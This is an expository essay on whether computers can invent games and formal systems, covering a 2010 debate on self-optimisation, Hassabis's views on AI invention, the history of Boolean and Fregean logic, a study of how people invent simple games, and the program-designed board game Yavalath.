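# Can computers invent games and formal systems, and what would that show about self-optimisation?

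## The claim that computers play games but do not invent them

Since the early decades of computing, people have used games to test machine intelligence, nearly always by having a program look for good moves under rules that people set. Inventing a game is a different task, as is inventing a formal system such as symbolic logic, the notation and rules logicians use to check arguments. Whether computers can do either is relevant to a dispute about self-optimisation, meaning a system's ability to improve itself or its successors. Some writers expect that a machine able to improve itself would do so faster and faster, until its abilities far exceeded those of humans. In a 2010 online debate about that prospect, one participant said that a computer inventing a popular game would be better evidence for self-optimisation than a computer beating chess grandmasters.

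### The 2010 debate

The debate began with an essay against runaway improvement. Its author argued that in almost any field, each doubling of resources brings the same gain in capability. A chess program gains roughly the same number of rating points each time its computing power doubles. Go programs followed the same pattern once they adopted Monte Carlo tree search, a method that judges a position by playing out many games from it. In chip design, each generation of computers already helps engineers design the next, and this has produced steady exponential growth without an explosion.

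The essay admitted one exception. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over five or six million years, and this brought a disproportionately large gain, the leap to general symbolic thought. The author explained that apes already had nearly everything else, so adding symbolic thought made their other abilities far more useful. Engineers have worked on symbols from the start, so the author argued that computers have no comparable gap to fill and will not make a similar leap.

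One critic objected that the essay merely asserted that no other leap exists, and proposed a program's rewriting of its own code as a candidate. A commenter then wrote that people invented symbolic logic, and that neither chimpanzees nor computers had done so. (The commenter was responding to a misquotation of the critic and apologised for it, but the remark does not depend on the misquotation.) The commenter also asked what it takes to notice gaps in one's own models, and oddities that one might turn into a system. The point, according to a later comment, was that some of the most interesting things people do are not obviously algorithmic, and that a computer that invented a popular game would be more impressive than one that beats grandmasters, and better evidence that self-optimisation is possible. The exchange ends with another participant asking what "algorithmic" was supposed to mean,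 and objecting that it is a human category, just like "interesting".

Three claims sit inside these remarks, and they call for different evidence.

The historical claim is that no computer has invented anything like symbolic logic or a popular game. One good counterexample would refute it. Yavalath, a board game designed by a program, already existed in 2010 and is a candidate.

The commenter wrote only that invention is not *obviously* an algorithm, which is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can carry out. That is hard to dispute, because nobody can write down the steps by which logicians arrived at their notation. But our not knowing the steps leaves open whether they exist. Programs now choose better Go moves than masters do, even though masters cannot fully write down how they choose theirs.

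A computer that invented games would make self-optimisation more credible only if inventing a game and improving oneself both require some ability that playing chess does not. The comment leaves out this premise, but the commenter's question about noticing gaps suggests what the ability might be. Designers give a chess program its problem, whereas a system that kept improving itself beyond their plans would have to find out for itself what was wrong with it and what was worth trying.

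A program that invented a popular game would refute the historical claim. It would also show that at least one act of invention is algorithmic, since everything an ordinary program does is algorithmic. But the program might still be poor evidence for self-optimisation if its designers had done the difficult part beforehand. Breaking a very small game into its parts helps to show where the difficult part might lie.

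### Noughts and crosses as a formal system

A formal system is a set of symbols with exact rules for which expressions are allowed and which steps may follow. Symbolic logic is one, and anybody can write the rules of a board game as one. For noughts and crosses, number the squares from 1 to 9, row by row, and write each position as a string of nine characters: X, O, or a dash for an empty square. The whole game then comes to this:

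- **Start.** The string consists of nine dashes.
- **Legal moves.** If the string holds as many Xs as Os, the first player replaces one dash with an X. Otherwise the second player replaces one dash with an O.
- **End.** Play stops when one of the eight lines (123, 456, 789, 147, 258, 369, 159, 357) holds three equal letters, and the player who completed it wins. If no dash remains and no line is complete, the game is a draw.

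The game closely resembles a system of logic, with the starting string as an axiom, legal moves as rules of inference, and the positions players can reach as theorems. Of the 3⁹ = 19,683 possible nine-character strings, only 5,478 are reachable. For example, players cannot reach three Xs followed by six dashes, because the second player would have had to skip two turns.

A program that invents games needs a notation for describing them, or a rule language, which limits what it can propose. A simple rule language might have four entries: the board's width, its height, the number of pieces in a row that makes a line, and whether completing a line wins or loses. Noughts and crosses is (3, 3, 3, wins). If each number can be any whole number from 1 to 19, the language can describe 19 × 19 × 19 × 2 = 13,718 games, many of them pointless, and a computer can list them all in a moment.

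Novelty can now mean three things. The first is a new move, such as opening in a corner instead of the centre, which changes none of the four entries. The second is a new rule in the same language, which changes one or more entries. For example, (15, 15, 5, wins) is five-in-a-row, known as gomoku, and in (3, 3, 3, loses) both players try to avoid making a line of three. The third is a rule that the language cannot express. The language can describe the usual 19 by 19 Go board, but Go also depends on capturing stones and enclosing territory. No entry can hold a rule such as "Remove the stones that you have surrounded". Extra computing power does not make such rules expressible, so someone or something has to extend the language.

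A program that invents games needs an evaluator to score the candidates it proposes and determine which to keep. The evaluator can be a formula, simulated play, a trained critic, or people. A game provides its own test for moves, because a move is good if it helps to win. There is no such definite test for games themselves, though some candidates clearly fail. In (3, 3, 2, wins), the first player can take the centre, which touches every other square, and complete a line of two on the next turn whatever the opponent does. A few simulated games are enough to show this flaw.

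Two players who pick squares at random draw about 13 per cent of their games of noughts and crosses, while two perfect players draw every game. An evaluator that rejects games with too many draws would keep noughts and crosses if it simulated random players, but reject it if it simulated perfect ones, even though children all over the world enjoy the game. The choice of simulated players therefore determines the result, and a person normally makes that choice before the program starts.

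### Exploring a space and changing it

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished exploratory from transformational creativity, and most writers on machine creativity now use her distinction. Exploratory creativity means finding new things within a fixed space of possibilities. Transformational creativity means changing the space so that things nobody could express before become possible. In the example, searching the 13,718 games is exploratory, however surprising the result, while adding an entry for capture is transformational.

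The distinction depends on which space one has in mind. For someone who knows only noughts and crosses, five-in-a-row is already a transformation, because no series of legal moves on the small board leads to it. For the author of the four-entry language, it is one more item in a list. A general-purpose programming language can express any board game with exact rules, so a program that writes its games in one would never need to extend the language and, by a strict reading, would never transform anything. But almost everything that can be written in such a language is worthless as a game, so finding a good one would depend on the search and the evaluator. Calling a program transformational therefore means little without specifying which space it started from and who defined that space.

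### Hassabis and the invention of Go

The best-known recent version of the 2010 remark comes from Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer, shares the commenter's reservations about chess. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he recalled the match between the world champion Garry Kasparov and IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Kasparov's brain impressed him more than the machine did, because Kasparov could compete with it as an equal and also speak five languages and drive a car.

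DeepMind chose Go for its own attempt. The game has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many to search one by one, and strong players rely on patterns and intuition. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) recounted how DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul in 2016. The match is remembered chiefly for AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) writes that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

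The essay also explains how AlphaGo came to play such moves. The program first learned plausible moves from the games of human experts. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and the training reinforced the strategies that won. During a match, it examined only the most promising lines of play and chose the move most likely to win. A later program, AlphaZero, learned without human games, starting with only the rules.

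But it started with the rules and with winning as its aim. In Boden's terms, move 37 is exploratory creativity of a very high order, because it found something that generations of professionals had missed in a space that people had laid out more than two thousand years ago. Hassabis makes the same distinction. In the anniversary essay, he calls the move a glimpse of what AI might do, but says that "true original invention" would require a system to invent "a game as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". He treats such creativity as a requirement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

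He had set out the underlying scale in October 2023, at a panel of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, whose recording and transcript CBMM (2023) published. It has three grades:

| Grade | What it consists in | Hassabis's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Averaging what one has seen into a new but typical instance | A new picture of a cat, made from all the cat pictures seen before |
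| Extrapolation | Going beyond what one has seen | Move 37; new pieces of music or poetry |
| Invention | Thinking "out of the box" | Inventing Go or chess; Picasso's coming up with cubism; a great mathematician's new conjecture |

He judged at the time that machines could extrapolate but not invent. He also said that he saw no magic in invention and expected future systems to be capable of it.

The other panellists were less sure what computers could not invent. Tomaso Poggio, the chair, had asked whether the models of the next few years could state a new and non-trivial mathematical conjecture. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, asked whether he was certain that the current model could not. When Poggio proposed the harder task of inventing group theory, a formal system that describes symmetry, Sutskever called that a pretty high bar and joked that nothing else would be left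 to do afterwards. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, complained that people keep making the task harder each time a machine succeeds. David Siegel, a computer scientist and hedge-fund manager, asked how anyone would measure creativity.

Siegel's question is awkward for Hassabis because his scale mixes two standards. His examples of invention all open up a new space, as Boden's transformational creativity does, but his test also requires quality, by which he means depth, elegance and something worth studying. A program could meet either standard without the other. It might find a superb game within a rule language that its designers wrote, or it might devise a kind of rule that nobody had thought of and use it to produce a tedious game. The commenter's word in 2010 was "popular", which is a third standard. Noughts and crosses is popular but has no depth for two careful adults.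 Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, trace their essay to a discussion of Hassabis's three tiers at the MIT panel, which led them to read Boden. Hassabis's scheme is related to Boden's but not identical to it.

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, Hassabis asks for several inventions on the level of such a game, some of them in physics or mathematics, before he would consider a system even a candidate for AGI. One of his tests is to train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In June 2026 he still described the decisive step as missing. *The link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he defines true creativity as forming a genuinely new concept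 that does more than extrapolate from what people already know.

In the conversation with Manyika, he also listed three conditions that make a problem suitable for the AI techniques of the day: it should amount to a search through a huge space of combinations, there should be data or a simulator from which to learn the shape of that space, and there should be a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Finding a move in Go meets all three. Inventing a game easily meets the first, and partly meets the second, since a computer can simulate play under any exact rules. It fails the third because no one has a formula for "as deep and elegant as Go".

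Hassabis supplies the premise that the 2010 comment lacked. In July 2025, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he imagined telling a system only to invent a game as good as Go. He thought the systems of that time would not be able to narrow this down to something tractable. He considered the instruction "make a better version of yourself" too unconstrained in the same way. By contrast, he said, AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's agent for discovering algorithms, makes steady, incremental improvements when it is given a precise target. It had already found a faster way to multiply matrices.

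Inventing games and self-improvement both require deciding first what would count as success. This makes the commenter's inference reasonable, and much stronger than an inference from chess, but it could still be wrong because the tasks differ in other ways. A system might learn what people value in games from the thousands that people have made, but no comparable stock of examples exists for better versions of itself. On the other hand, self-improvement sometimes has an objective that game design lacks. For example, a program that runs faster and gives the same answers can be judged better without relying on taste.

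## How people invented symbolic logic, and how they invent simple games

The commenter of 2010 compared computers with people, who had invented symbolic logic while computers had not. But several people needed more than sixty years to give symbolic logic roughly its present form, whereas most people can make up a small board game in a couple of minutes. Historians have documented the logicians' work in detail, and psychologists have recently studied how ordinary people make up games.

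### Boole turns logic into algebra

Until the nineteenth century, European logic was largely Aristotle's. It dealt with four kinds of sentence: all X are Y, no X are Y, some X are Y, and some X are not Y. Students learned a catalogue of valid syllogisms, which are arguments that infer one such sentence from two others, as in "All Greeks are human, all humans are mortal, so all Greeks are mortal." The catalogue included no general method for arguments with many premises or complicated terms.

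George Boole (1815–1864) taught himself advanced mathematics while running a small school in Lincoln. His sister wrote in a biography, quoted in *Annotated Version of Boole’s Algebra of Logic* (Burris, 2022), that he had believed since boyhood that logic could become a mathematical science, and had often made himself ill trying to prove it. In the spring of 1847, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan and the philosopher Sir William Hamilton quarrelled in public over who deserved credit for a small extension of Aristotle's logic. The quarrel brought Boole back to the idea, and by the end of October he had finished an 82-page book, *The Mathematical Analysis of Logic*.

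Boole could work so fast because he already had most of the tools. British mathematicians had begun to treat algebra as a set of rules for handling symbols, whatever the symbols stood for. In 1844 he had won a Royal Society gold medal for applying this approach to differential equations. Mathematicians using it write D for the operation "take the rate of change" and then handle D² − D − 2 like an ordinary polynomial, although D is not a number. Writing two operations side by side means carrying out one after the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole*, this convention probably gave Boole his multiplication for logic.

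Boole let x stand for the act of selecting all the Xs from a collection. Then xy means selecting the Ys and, from among them, the Xs, which leaves the things that are both. Selecting the sheep and then the horned ones gives the horned sheep, and so does the reverse order. Hence xy = yx, just as with numbers. But selecting the sheep a second time changes nothing, so

xx = x.

Among numbers, only 0 and 1 satisfy x = xx. Boole made this equation a law for every symbol that stands for a selection, and otherwise kept the ordinary rules of algebra. He wrote 1 for the universe, so if x stands for everything that is X, 1 − x stands for everything that is not X. Rearranging x = xx then gives x(1 − x) = 0, which means that nothing is both X and not X.

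"All A are B" means that no A lies outside B, so it becomes a(1 − b) = 0. The syllogism about the Greeks turns into a short calculation:

1. All A are B: a(1 − b) = 0, so a = ab.
2. All B are C: b(1 − c) = 0, so b = bc.
3. Replace b in line 1 with bc: a = a(bc).
4. Regroup: a = (ab)c.
5. By line 1, ab equals a, so a = ac.
6. Therefore a(1 − c) = 0: all A are C.

Nobody has to think about Greeks or mortality to get from line 3 to line 6. Boole himself used a rule from ordinary algebra for eliminating an unknown from two equations. Here the rule produces the conclusion in one step.

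Boole already had an evaluator for this part of the work. At first he aimed only to express the accepted logic, so he could check his equations against syllogisms that everybody thought valid. Burris suspects that the book would have been forgotten if Boole had stopped there. But its final pages contain general theorems about such equations, and in *The Laws of Thought* (1854) Boole developed these theorems into a method for drawing conclusions from any number of premises about any number of classes.

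The 1854 book also contains a simpler test of validity. Since only 0 and 1 satisfy xx = x, an argument is valid in logic exactly when it holds in ordinary algebra with every symbol restricted to 0 and 1. In the example, the conclusion a(1 − c) = 0 can fail only if a is 1 and c is 0. The first premise then requires b to be 1 and the second requires it to be 0, so the premises cannot both hold while the conclusion fails.

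Boole allowed the sum x + y to stand for a class only if X and Y had no members in common, an awkward restriction that he always defended. In 1863 William Stanley Jevons, an economist and logician, wrote to him that x + x should equal x, because adding the sheep to the sheep gives the sheep. Boole refused because he wanted to keep ordinary algebra, where x + x = x implies x = 0, which would make every class empty. Jevons gave up ordinary algebra instead, and in 1864 he published a version with the rule Boole had rejected, which is essentially what we now call Boolean algebra.

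Boole's explanation of why his method worked was also faulty. He took his axioms from his mentor Duncan Gregory, and they were too weak to justify some elementary steps. Some of his calculations passed through expressions, such as 1 + 1, that don't stand for any class. The method nevertheless gives correct results for sentences about "all" and "no", but nobody explained why until Theodore Hailperin in 1976.

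### Frege and sentences inside sentences

Boole's algebra could not do justice to sentences such as these:

- Every number has a larger one.
- One number is larger than all.

For whole numbers, "every number has a larger number" is true and "some number is larger than all others" is false. Boole could have written the first sentence as n(1 − h) = 0, with n for numbers and h for things that have a larger number. But the letter h doesn't show the relation "larger than", and no calculation can recover it. The second sentence would need a new letter with no visible connection to h, even though, if one number were larger than all others, each of the others would have a larger number.

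Modern logic uses the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"), and the sentences differ only in the order of these signs:

- ∀x ∃y (y > x)
- ∃y ∀x (y > x)

You can think of the order as the order of moves in a game. In the upper line, your opponent names a number x and you must name a larger number y, so you can always win by adding 1. In the lower line, you must name y first. Your opponent can then repeat your number, and you lose because no number is larger than itself.

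Gottlob Frege, a mathematician at Jena, supplied the missing notation in his 1879 book *Begriffsschrift* ("concept script"). He began by dropping the division of sentences into subject and predicate that logicians had relied on since Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic* (2023) quotes his example, "Hydrogen is lighter than carbon dioxide". One can replace "hydrogen" with "oxygen" or "nitrogen" and leave the rest alone. Frege called the constant part a function and the replaceable part its argument. One can also take "carbon dioxide" as the argument and "is heavier than hydrogen" as the function.

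Frege then introduced a sign that means "this holds whatever the argument", with a letter to mark the argument's place. He allowed one such sign to stand within the scope of another, and this nesting distinguishes the two sentences about numbers. He did not need another sign for "there is", because he could write "some number is larger than x" as "not every number fails to be larger than x".

Like Boole, Frege took his main tool from mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege (1848—1925)* finds the beginnings of his logic in an 1874 thesis on complex mathematical functions, and the subtitle of his 1879 book describes the notation as modelled on that of arithmetic. Scholars still dispute how much of the logic was new, since Boole, De Morgan and others had developed parts of it. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce and his student O. H. Mitchell arrived at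 quantifiers independently in the 1880s.

Frege's contemporaries did not much like his notation, which spread formulas across the page in two dimensions. *Begriffsschrift* is now a landmark, but according to *The Analytic Tradition in Philosophy, Volume 1*, the importance of his work was not widely recognised until several decades after his death in 1925. A technical assessment also came late, in 1934, when the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz proved that Frege's six axioms for "not" and "if", in modern transcription, were complete for that part of logic, and that one of them was unnecessary.

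### Russell's paradox

Frege wanted to show that arithmetic is part of logic. To define numbers in logical terms he needed collections of things, and he added them in a later work, *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* ("Basic Laws of Arithmetic"), whose volumes appeared in 1893 and 1903. One of its axioms in effect guaranteed a collection for every condition that one could state. In June 1902, while the second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about a condition that caused trouble:

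1. Some collections are not members of themselves. The collection of all sheep, for example, is not a sheep.
2. "Is a collection that is not a member of itself" is a condition, so there is a collection R of everything that meets it.
3. Suppose that R is a member of R. Then R meets the condition, so R is not a member of R.
4. Suppose instead that R is not a member of R. Then R meets the condition, so R is a member of R.

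Both assumptions lead to a contradiction. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so Frege's system could prove that 2 + 2 = 5 as well as that 2 + 2 = 4. Frege proposed a weaker axiom in an afterword to the second volume, but later logicians derived a contradiction from that version too.

Bertrand Russell and Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, each published a repair of the foundations in 1908. Russell sorted objects into levels and allowed a collection to contain only things from the level below. "R is a member of R" is then not a legal expression, so it is neither true nor false. He and Alfred North Whitehead built *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913) on this theory of types. In Zermelo's system, a condition can only pick out members of a set that one already has. Applying Russell's condition to a set A produces a set R that is not a member of A, but no contradiction.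 Since this works for any A, no set contains everything, which is harmless.

Abraham Fraenkel and Thoralf Skolem proposed a further axiom in 1922, and most mathematicians now use the extended system as their foundation. Gödel's theorems rule out the kind of consistency proof mathematicians had hoped for, so they trust the system largely because nobody has found a contradiction in it.

The paradox did not affect the quantifiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Frege's later logic is consistent without the part that deals with collections. In Boden's terms, the quantifiers are a clear case of transformational creativity, because they allowed exact statements that the older notation could not express. The repairs also changed the conceptual space, but by adding restrictions.

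### What the logicians needed

Both inventions fit the commenter's remark about noticing gaps and oddities. Boole's law xx = x is an oddity because it looks like a mistake in arithmetic, and a more cautious mathematician might have concluded that algebra does not fit logic. Frege's example is a gap, because logic had no adequate notation for the sentences with nested "every" and "some" that mathematicians constantly used. Both inventors already knew a well-developed mathematical tool and saw that it would fit a subject it wasn't designed for.

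Neither Boole nor Frege judged his own system reliably. Boole rejected the improvement that made his algebra easy to use, and Frege had published his faulty axiom nine years before Russell wrote to him about the contradiction. Outsiders found the weaknesses, partly because a formal system can fail in a definite way. A contradiction is as conclusive as a forced win for the first player in a badly designed game. Consistency alone does not make a system worth having, though, and people took decades to judge whether these systems were.

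A community invented symbolic logic over the sixty-one years between Boole's first book and the repairs of 1908. Its members borrowed from mathematics and corrected one another, so it would be hard to name one person as the inventor.

### What 484 people made up in a few minutes

Ordinary invention is easier to observe. *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (Collins, Todd and colleagues, 2025) analysed 484 two-player grid games, each invented by a different online participant. The games came from *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which collected them as part of a larger project on how people judge games they have never played.

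Each participant first read the rules of 11 games and, without playing them, rated either how fun or how fair each would be. One was noughts and crosses. The other ten came from a bank of 120 variants in which, for example, the second player could move twice or getting three in a row meant losing. Participants then had to invent a game they would find fun and type in its board size and rules. They had to spend at least a minute on this and could try out moves on an empty on-screen board. About half took two minutes or more.

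Most participants stayed close to the examples they had seen. Of the 301 people whose examples included a game with double moves, 53 (18 per cent) put multiple moves into their own game, compared with 2 of the 59 (3 per cent) who had seen no such game. Of the 173 people who had seen a game in which a player loses by completing a line, 13 used that idea, compared with 1 of the 188 who had not. The researchers drew the examples from the bank, so participants' own tastes did not determine what they saw, and the examples themselves probably influenced the inventions.

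Some participants added new kinds of rules. In 4.8 per cent of cases the aim was to make a particular shape, such as an L or a plus sign, although every example had involved straight lines. One participant required the winner to shout "Floofy", and another let the second player remove one of the first player's pieces once in the game.

How new such rules are depends, as before, on the starting space. Collins and colleagues wrote a restricted rule language that covered the 121 original games and could also express more than 80 per cent of the invented ones. It could not express rules about shapes or removing pieces. But everybody has seen a plus sign, and anyone who has played draughts knows about removing pieces. The participants who used such rules seem to have gone beyond their examples by bringing in ideas from elsewhere, as Boole and Frege did on a much larger scale.

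### Did they imagine playing the games?

Collins and colleagues suspected that people do more than recombine familiar rules. In their proposed model, a person first thinks of a game that resembles known games, then imagines how play would go to judge whether it would be fun. Programs that design board games use a similar loop of proposing and evaluating.

To test the model, the researchers calculated a number for each stage. For the proposal stage, a small language model estimated how probable a game was, given the examples. For the evaluation stage, a program that imitates a beginner played each game against itself 200 times, looking for moves that made quick progress towards winning without planning far ahead. The researchers turned the results into a predicted fun score, based on whether the game was balanced, gave a thoughtful player an advantage over a random one, and lasted a reasonable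 time. They had weighted these features using people's ratings of the original 121 games.

They combined the numbers as follows:

score of a game = log P + θ × U

Here P is the probability from the proposal stage, U is the predicted fun, and θ is the weight given to fun. In the model, the probability that somebody submits a game is proportional to the exponential of this score. If θ is 0, imagined play makes no difference. The best fit to the 484 participants' games, as far as the program could simulate them, was θ = 5.7. For example, five-in-a-row on a 10 by 10 board has a predicted fun of 0.59, and noughts and crosses has 0.43. If both were equally likely to come to mind, the model would predict that people submit five-in-a-row about two and a half times as often, since e^(5.7 × 0.16) ≈ 2.5.

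Adding the fun score greatly improved the model's fit. The chi-squared statistic for the improvement was 214.6, and about 4 would have been statistically significant with one added parameter. The model also fits the most frequent inventions, which have high predicted fun scores. Nineteen people submitted five-in-a-row on a 10 by 10 board, though only two of them had seen it among their examples, and 15 submitted four-in-a-row on the same board.

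This is stronger evidence about the set of games as a whole than about how anyone came up with them. The model mainly had to distinguish people's games from 1,000 random ones, whose width and height the researchers drew separately from 1 to 12. A long, narrow board was therefore as likely as a square one, and anyone with a little experience of board games would avoid many of these candidates without imagining any moves. Some participants may also have remembered five-in-a-row, which is a traditional game, and Collins and colleagues mention that people may just like the number 10.

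Participants generally expected their games to be fun, but their ratings had almost no relation to the scores from simulated play. One person described five-in-a-row on a 5 by 5 board, which is so small that sensible players will usually draw. Coloured cells and clicks to confirm each move made the game sound new. Perhaps the inventor judged how the description sounded, without picturing anyone playing the game.

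### How good the games were

A further 227 people rated 108 of the inventions. The median score was 59.8 out of 100, compared with 42 for the original games in the earlier experiment. The two groups of raters are probably harder to compare because the original set included many deliberately dull games. Noughts and crosses scored 55 in the earlier group and 62 in the new one, slightly above the median invention.

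The raters then invented 213 games of their own in a second round. Those who spent more time departed further from the original rules. The restricted rule language could express 77 per cent of the games from people who took less than a minute and a half, but only 41 per cent from those who took more than three minutes. (The paper gives an overall figure of 67 per cent, but its figures for the three time groups imply about 52.) Greater novelty did not raise predicted fun, which was about the same in the second round as in the first.

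Collins and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. Their experiment is a fair picture of casual invention but a poor guide to what professional designers can do. The participants were novices, their pay did not depend on the quality of the game, and some clearly did not try. The model also stops after a single evaluation, whereas a serious designer plays a draft with other people, finds out what is wrong with it and changes the rules.

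### Which humans to compare with

Whether computers can invent the way humans do depends on which humans we compare them with. Most of the 484 participants recombined rules they had just read, which a program could also do with a simple rule language. A few added a kind of rule that their examples lacked. Matching those few would be harder, but it still would not require inventing a good game.

Symbolic logic sets a far higher standard, and it would be unfair to expect one program, working alone for a few hours, to match what logicians achieved together over two generations. Borrowing shouldn't count against a program either, since Boole and Frege borrowed their most important tools. But Jevons and Russell belonged to the community that invented symbolic logic, and their criticism was part of the inventing. So if people have to tell a program which of its ideas are good, they have done part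 of the inventing themselves.

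## Yavalath, a published board game designed by a program

In November 2007 a computer program called Ludi put together the rules of Yavalath, a game for two players with black and white pieces on a hexagonal board. Cameron Browne wrote Ludi for his doctorate at Queensland University of Technology. The Spanish publisher Nestorgames released Yavalath in July 2009, making it the first computer-invented board game to go on sale.

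In *Brief interview with Dr Cameron Browne* (Nathan, 2018), Browne says he got the idea after writing a book about Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and then another about the hundreds of games related to it. Many of these games combined the same few rules in different ways and on different boards. It seemed obvious to him that a computer could recombine the rules and test the results. Barney Pell's program METAGAME had already generated chess-like games in the early 1990s, but it drew them at random from a grammar and did not test whether they were any good.

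### Games as trees

Ludi stores each game as a tree of rule elements, or ludemes. Nelson, Togelius and colleagues, in *Rules and mechanics*, a textbook chapter that Browne co-wrote, give noughts and crosses as an example. In plain words, its tree looks like this:

```
noughts and crosses
    players: White and Black
    board
        tiling: squares, diagonals count
        shape: square
        size: 3 by 3
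    end
        three in a row: wins
```

The tree has no rule for moves because, by default in this language, players take turns adding a piece to an empty cell.

The language has more than 200 keywords. Each stands for a rule or a piece of equipment and runs code that Browne wrote. This keeps the descriptions short and readable, but the program cannot use a rule that he did not foresee. The language covers only games for two players who take turns, with no chance and no hidden information, and even there it has large gaps. Most of the existing games that Browne collected for the program to start from needed new keywords, which he told Nathan was the most annoying part of the project.

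### Breeding and rejecting games

Browne gave Ludi 79 existing games, which were all the ones he could think of and describe in the time he had. The program then ran an evolutionary search:

1. It picks two parents from the population, favouring games with high scores.
2. It crosses them by exchanging branches of their trees, and mutates the child by changing some of its elements.
3. It discards the child if the rules break the grammar or contain impossible values.
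4. It also discards games that take too long to simulate, end in too many draws or closely resemble a game already in the population.
5. It plays each remaining game against itself, scores it and adds it to the population.

Suppose one parent is noughts and crosses and the other is a game on a hexagonal board. Swapping their board branches produces three-in-a-row on hexagons. A mutation can then change "three in a row wins" to "three in a row loses", and a later cross with a third game can add "four in a row wins". The result would be Yavalath, although its real ancestry may have been different.

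The program also named the games, using letter frequencies from a list of Tolkien-style names. This produced "Yavalath", "Elrostir" and "Ndengrod".

Making a child took milliseconds, and most children were malformed. Browne didn't record how many the program threw away, but he speaks of countless millions. Measuring a well-formed game took between several minutes and several hours. He remembers the search running for two weeks on three ordinary desktop computers, two in London and one in Brisbane, while the textbook chapter gives a week. He paused the programs now and then to look at the results, but otherwise left them alone. They produced 1,389 new games.

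### Scoring a game nobody has played

Browne considered measuring a game's quality the biggest technical hurdle, and most of his thesis work went into it. He began with 57 measures. According to *The evolution of fun* (Sorenson and Pasquier, 2010), they came from sources including psychology, subjective aesthetics and correspondence with game designers.

Ludi used some measures to screen out games that hardly work at all. It rejected a game if more than half of the simulated matches were draws, if playing one colour, or moving first or second, gave too great an advantage, or if the average match was too short or too long. Only 19 of the 1,389 games (1.4 per cent) passed.

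Other measures concern the course of play. After every move the program estimates the strength of each side's position, and after the game it works out how far the eventual winner was ahead or behind at each point. If the winner's lead ran 0.1, −0.3, −0.5, −0.2, 0.4, 1, the winner was losing for three moves before recovering, which counts as drama. A game in which the lead rose steadily from 0.1 to 1 would have none. Further measures include how long the outcome stays uncertain and whether a single move can transform a position.

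A list of measures doesn't show which of them matter to players, so Browne ran a survey. Participants played the 79 source games in pairs and stated which of the two they preferred. Meanwhile, Ludi played the same games against itself and recorded all 57 measures. Browne compared the two sets of results and, according to Nathan (2018), in *Cameron Browne’s “Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games”*, kept the 17 measures that best matched people's preferences. He then dropped one of them, "puzzle quality", because it took too much computing. The final score is a weighted sum:

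score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

Here each a is a measurement and each w is the weight that Browne gave it on the strength of the survey.

With 57 measures and only 79 games, some measures would match people's preferences by luck. A fairer test is whether the score predicts preferences among games not used to set the weights. Browne ran such a test by asking some of the original participants to compare the 19 survivors. Ndengrod ranked first with both the players and Ludi, while Yavalath ranked second with the players and fourth with Ludi. Browne reported these results in the slides for a 2012 prize entry, *Evolutionary Game Design* (Browne, 2012), and described the overall correlation as good. In SIGEVO's *Computer designed board game wins 2012 Humies*, he is most surprised that the program could both predict people's enjoyment and design a compelling game.

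The test was small, and both rankings may share a bias. The participants played against Ludi, which played line-making games well but some others poorly, and Browne suspects that people enjoyed games more when the computer played them well. The program also used lines far more than any other material during its search, so its success is stronger evidence about games of that kind than about board games in general.

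### How Yavalath works

The board is a hexagon with five cells along each side, 61 in all. Players take turns placing a piece of their own colour on an empty cell. You win by making a line of four or more, but you lose if you make a line of three without making four at the same time. A full board with no winner or loser is a draw, which hardly ever happens.

In the position below, letters mark the rows, and the cells in each row are numbered from the left. White (W) had pieces on e3 and e6, Black (B) had pieces on c5 and d5, and White has just played e4. The x marks the empty cell e5.

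```
a       . . . . .
b      . . . . . .
c     . . . . B . .
d    . . . . B . . .
e   . . W W x W . . .
f    . . . . . . . .
g     . . . . . . .
h      . . . . . .
i       . . . . .
```

1. White threatens to play e5, which would complete the line e3, e4, e5, e6 and win.
2. Black has only two pieces on the board and cannot win first, so Black has to block. Only e5 will do.
3. But a black piece on e5 completes the line c5, d5, e5. That is a three and not a four, so Black loses.

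In ordinary four-in-a-row, a player can build three adjacent pieces and then extend them at either end. In Yavalath, making those three loses the game, so a player can complete a four only by filling a gap inside it. Each line that threatens to become a four therefore has exactly one cell where the opponent can block it, and the attacker in effect chooses the opponent's next move.

Forcing moves can also go wrong. A puzzle in *Yavalath* (Browne, 2011), the book chapter on the game, shows a position where Black is about to force a win, so White must keep attacking. White has three forcing moves. Two of them lose, because Black's block creates a new threat and White's forced answer to it makes a line of three. The third forces Black to make two harmless blocks and then one that loses the game. Good players gradually learn to see this in advance by following several forced replies in their heads.

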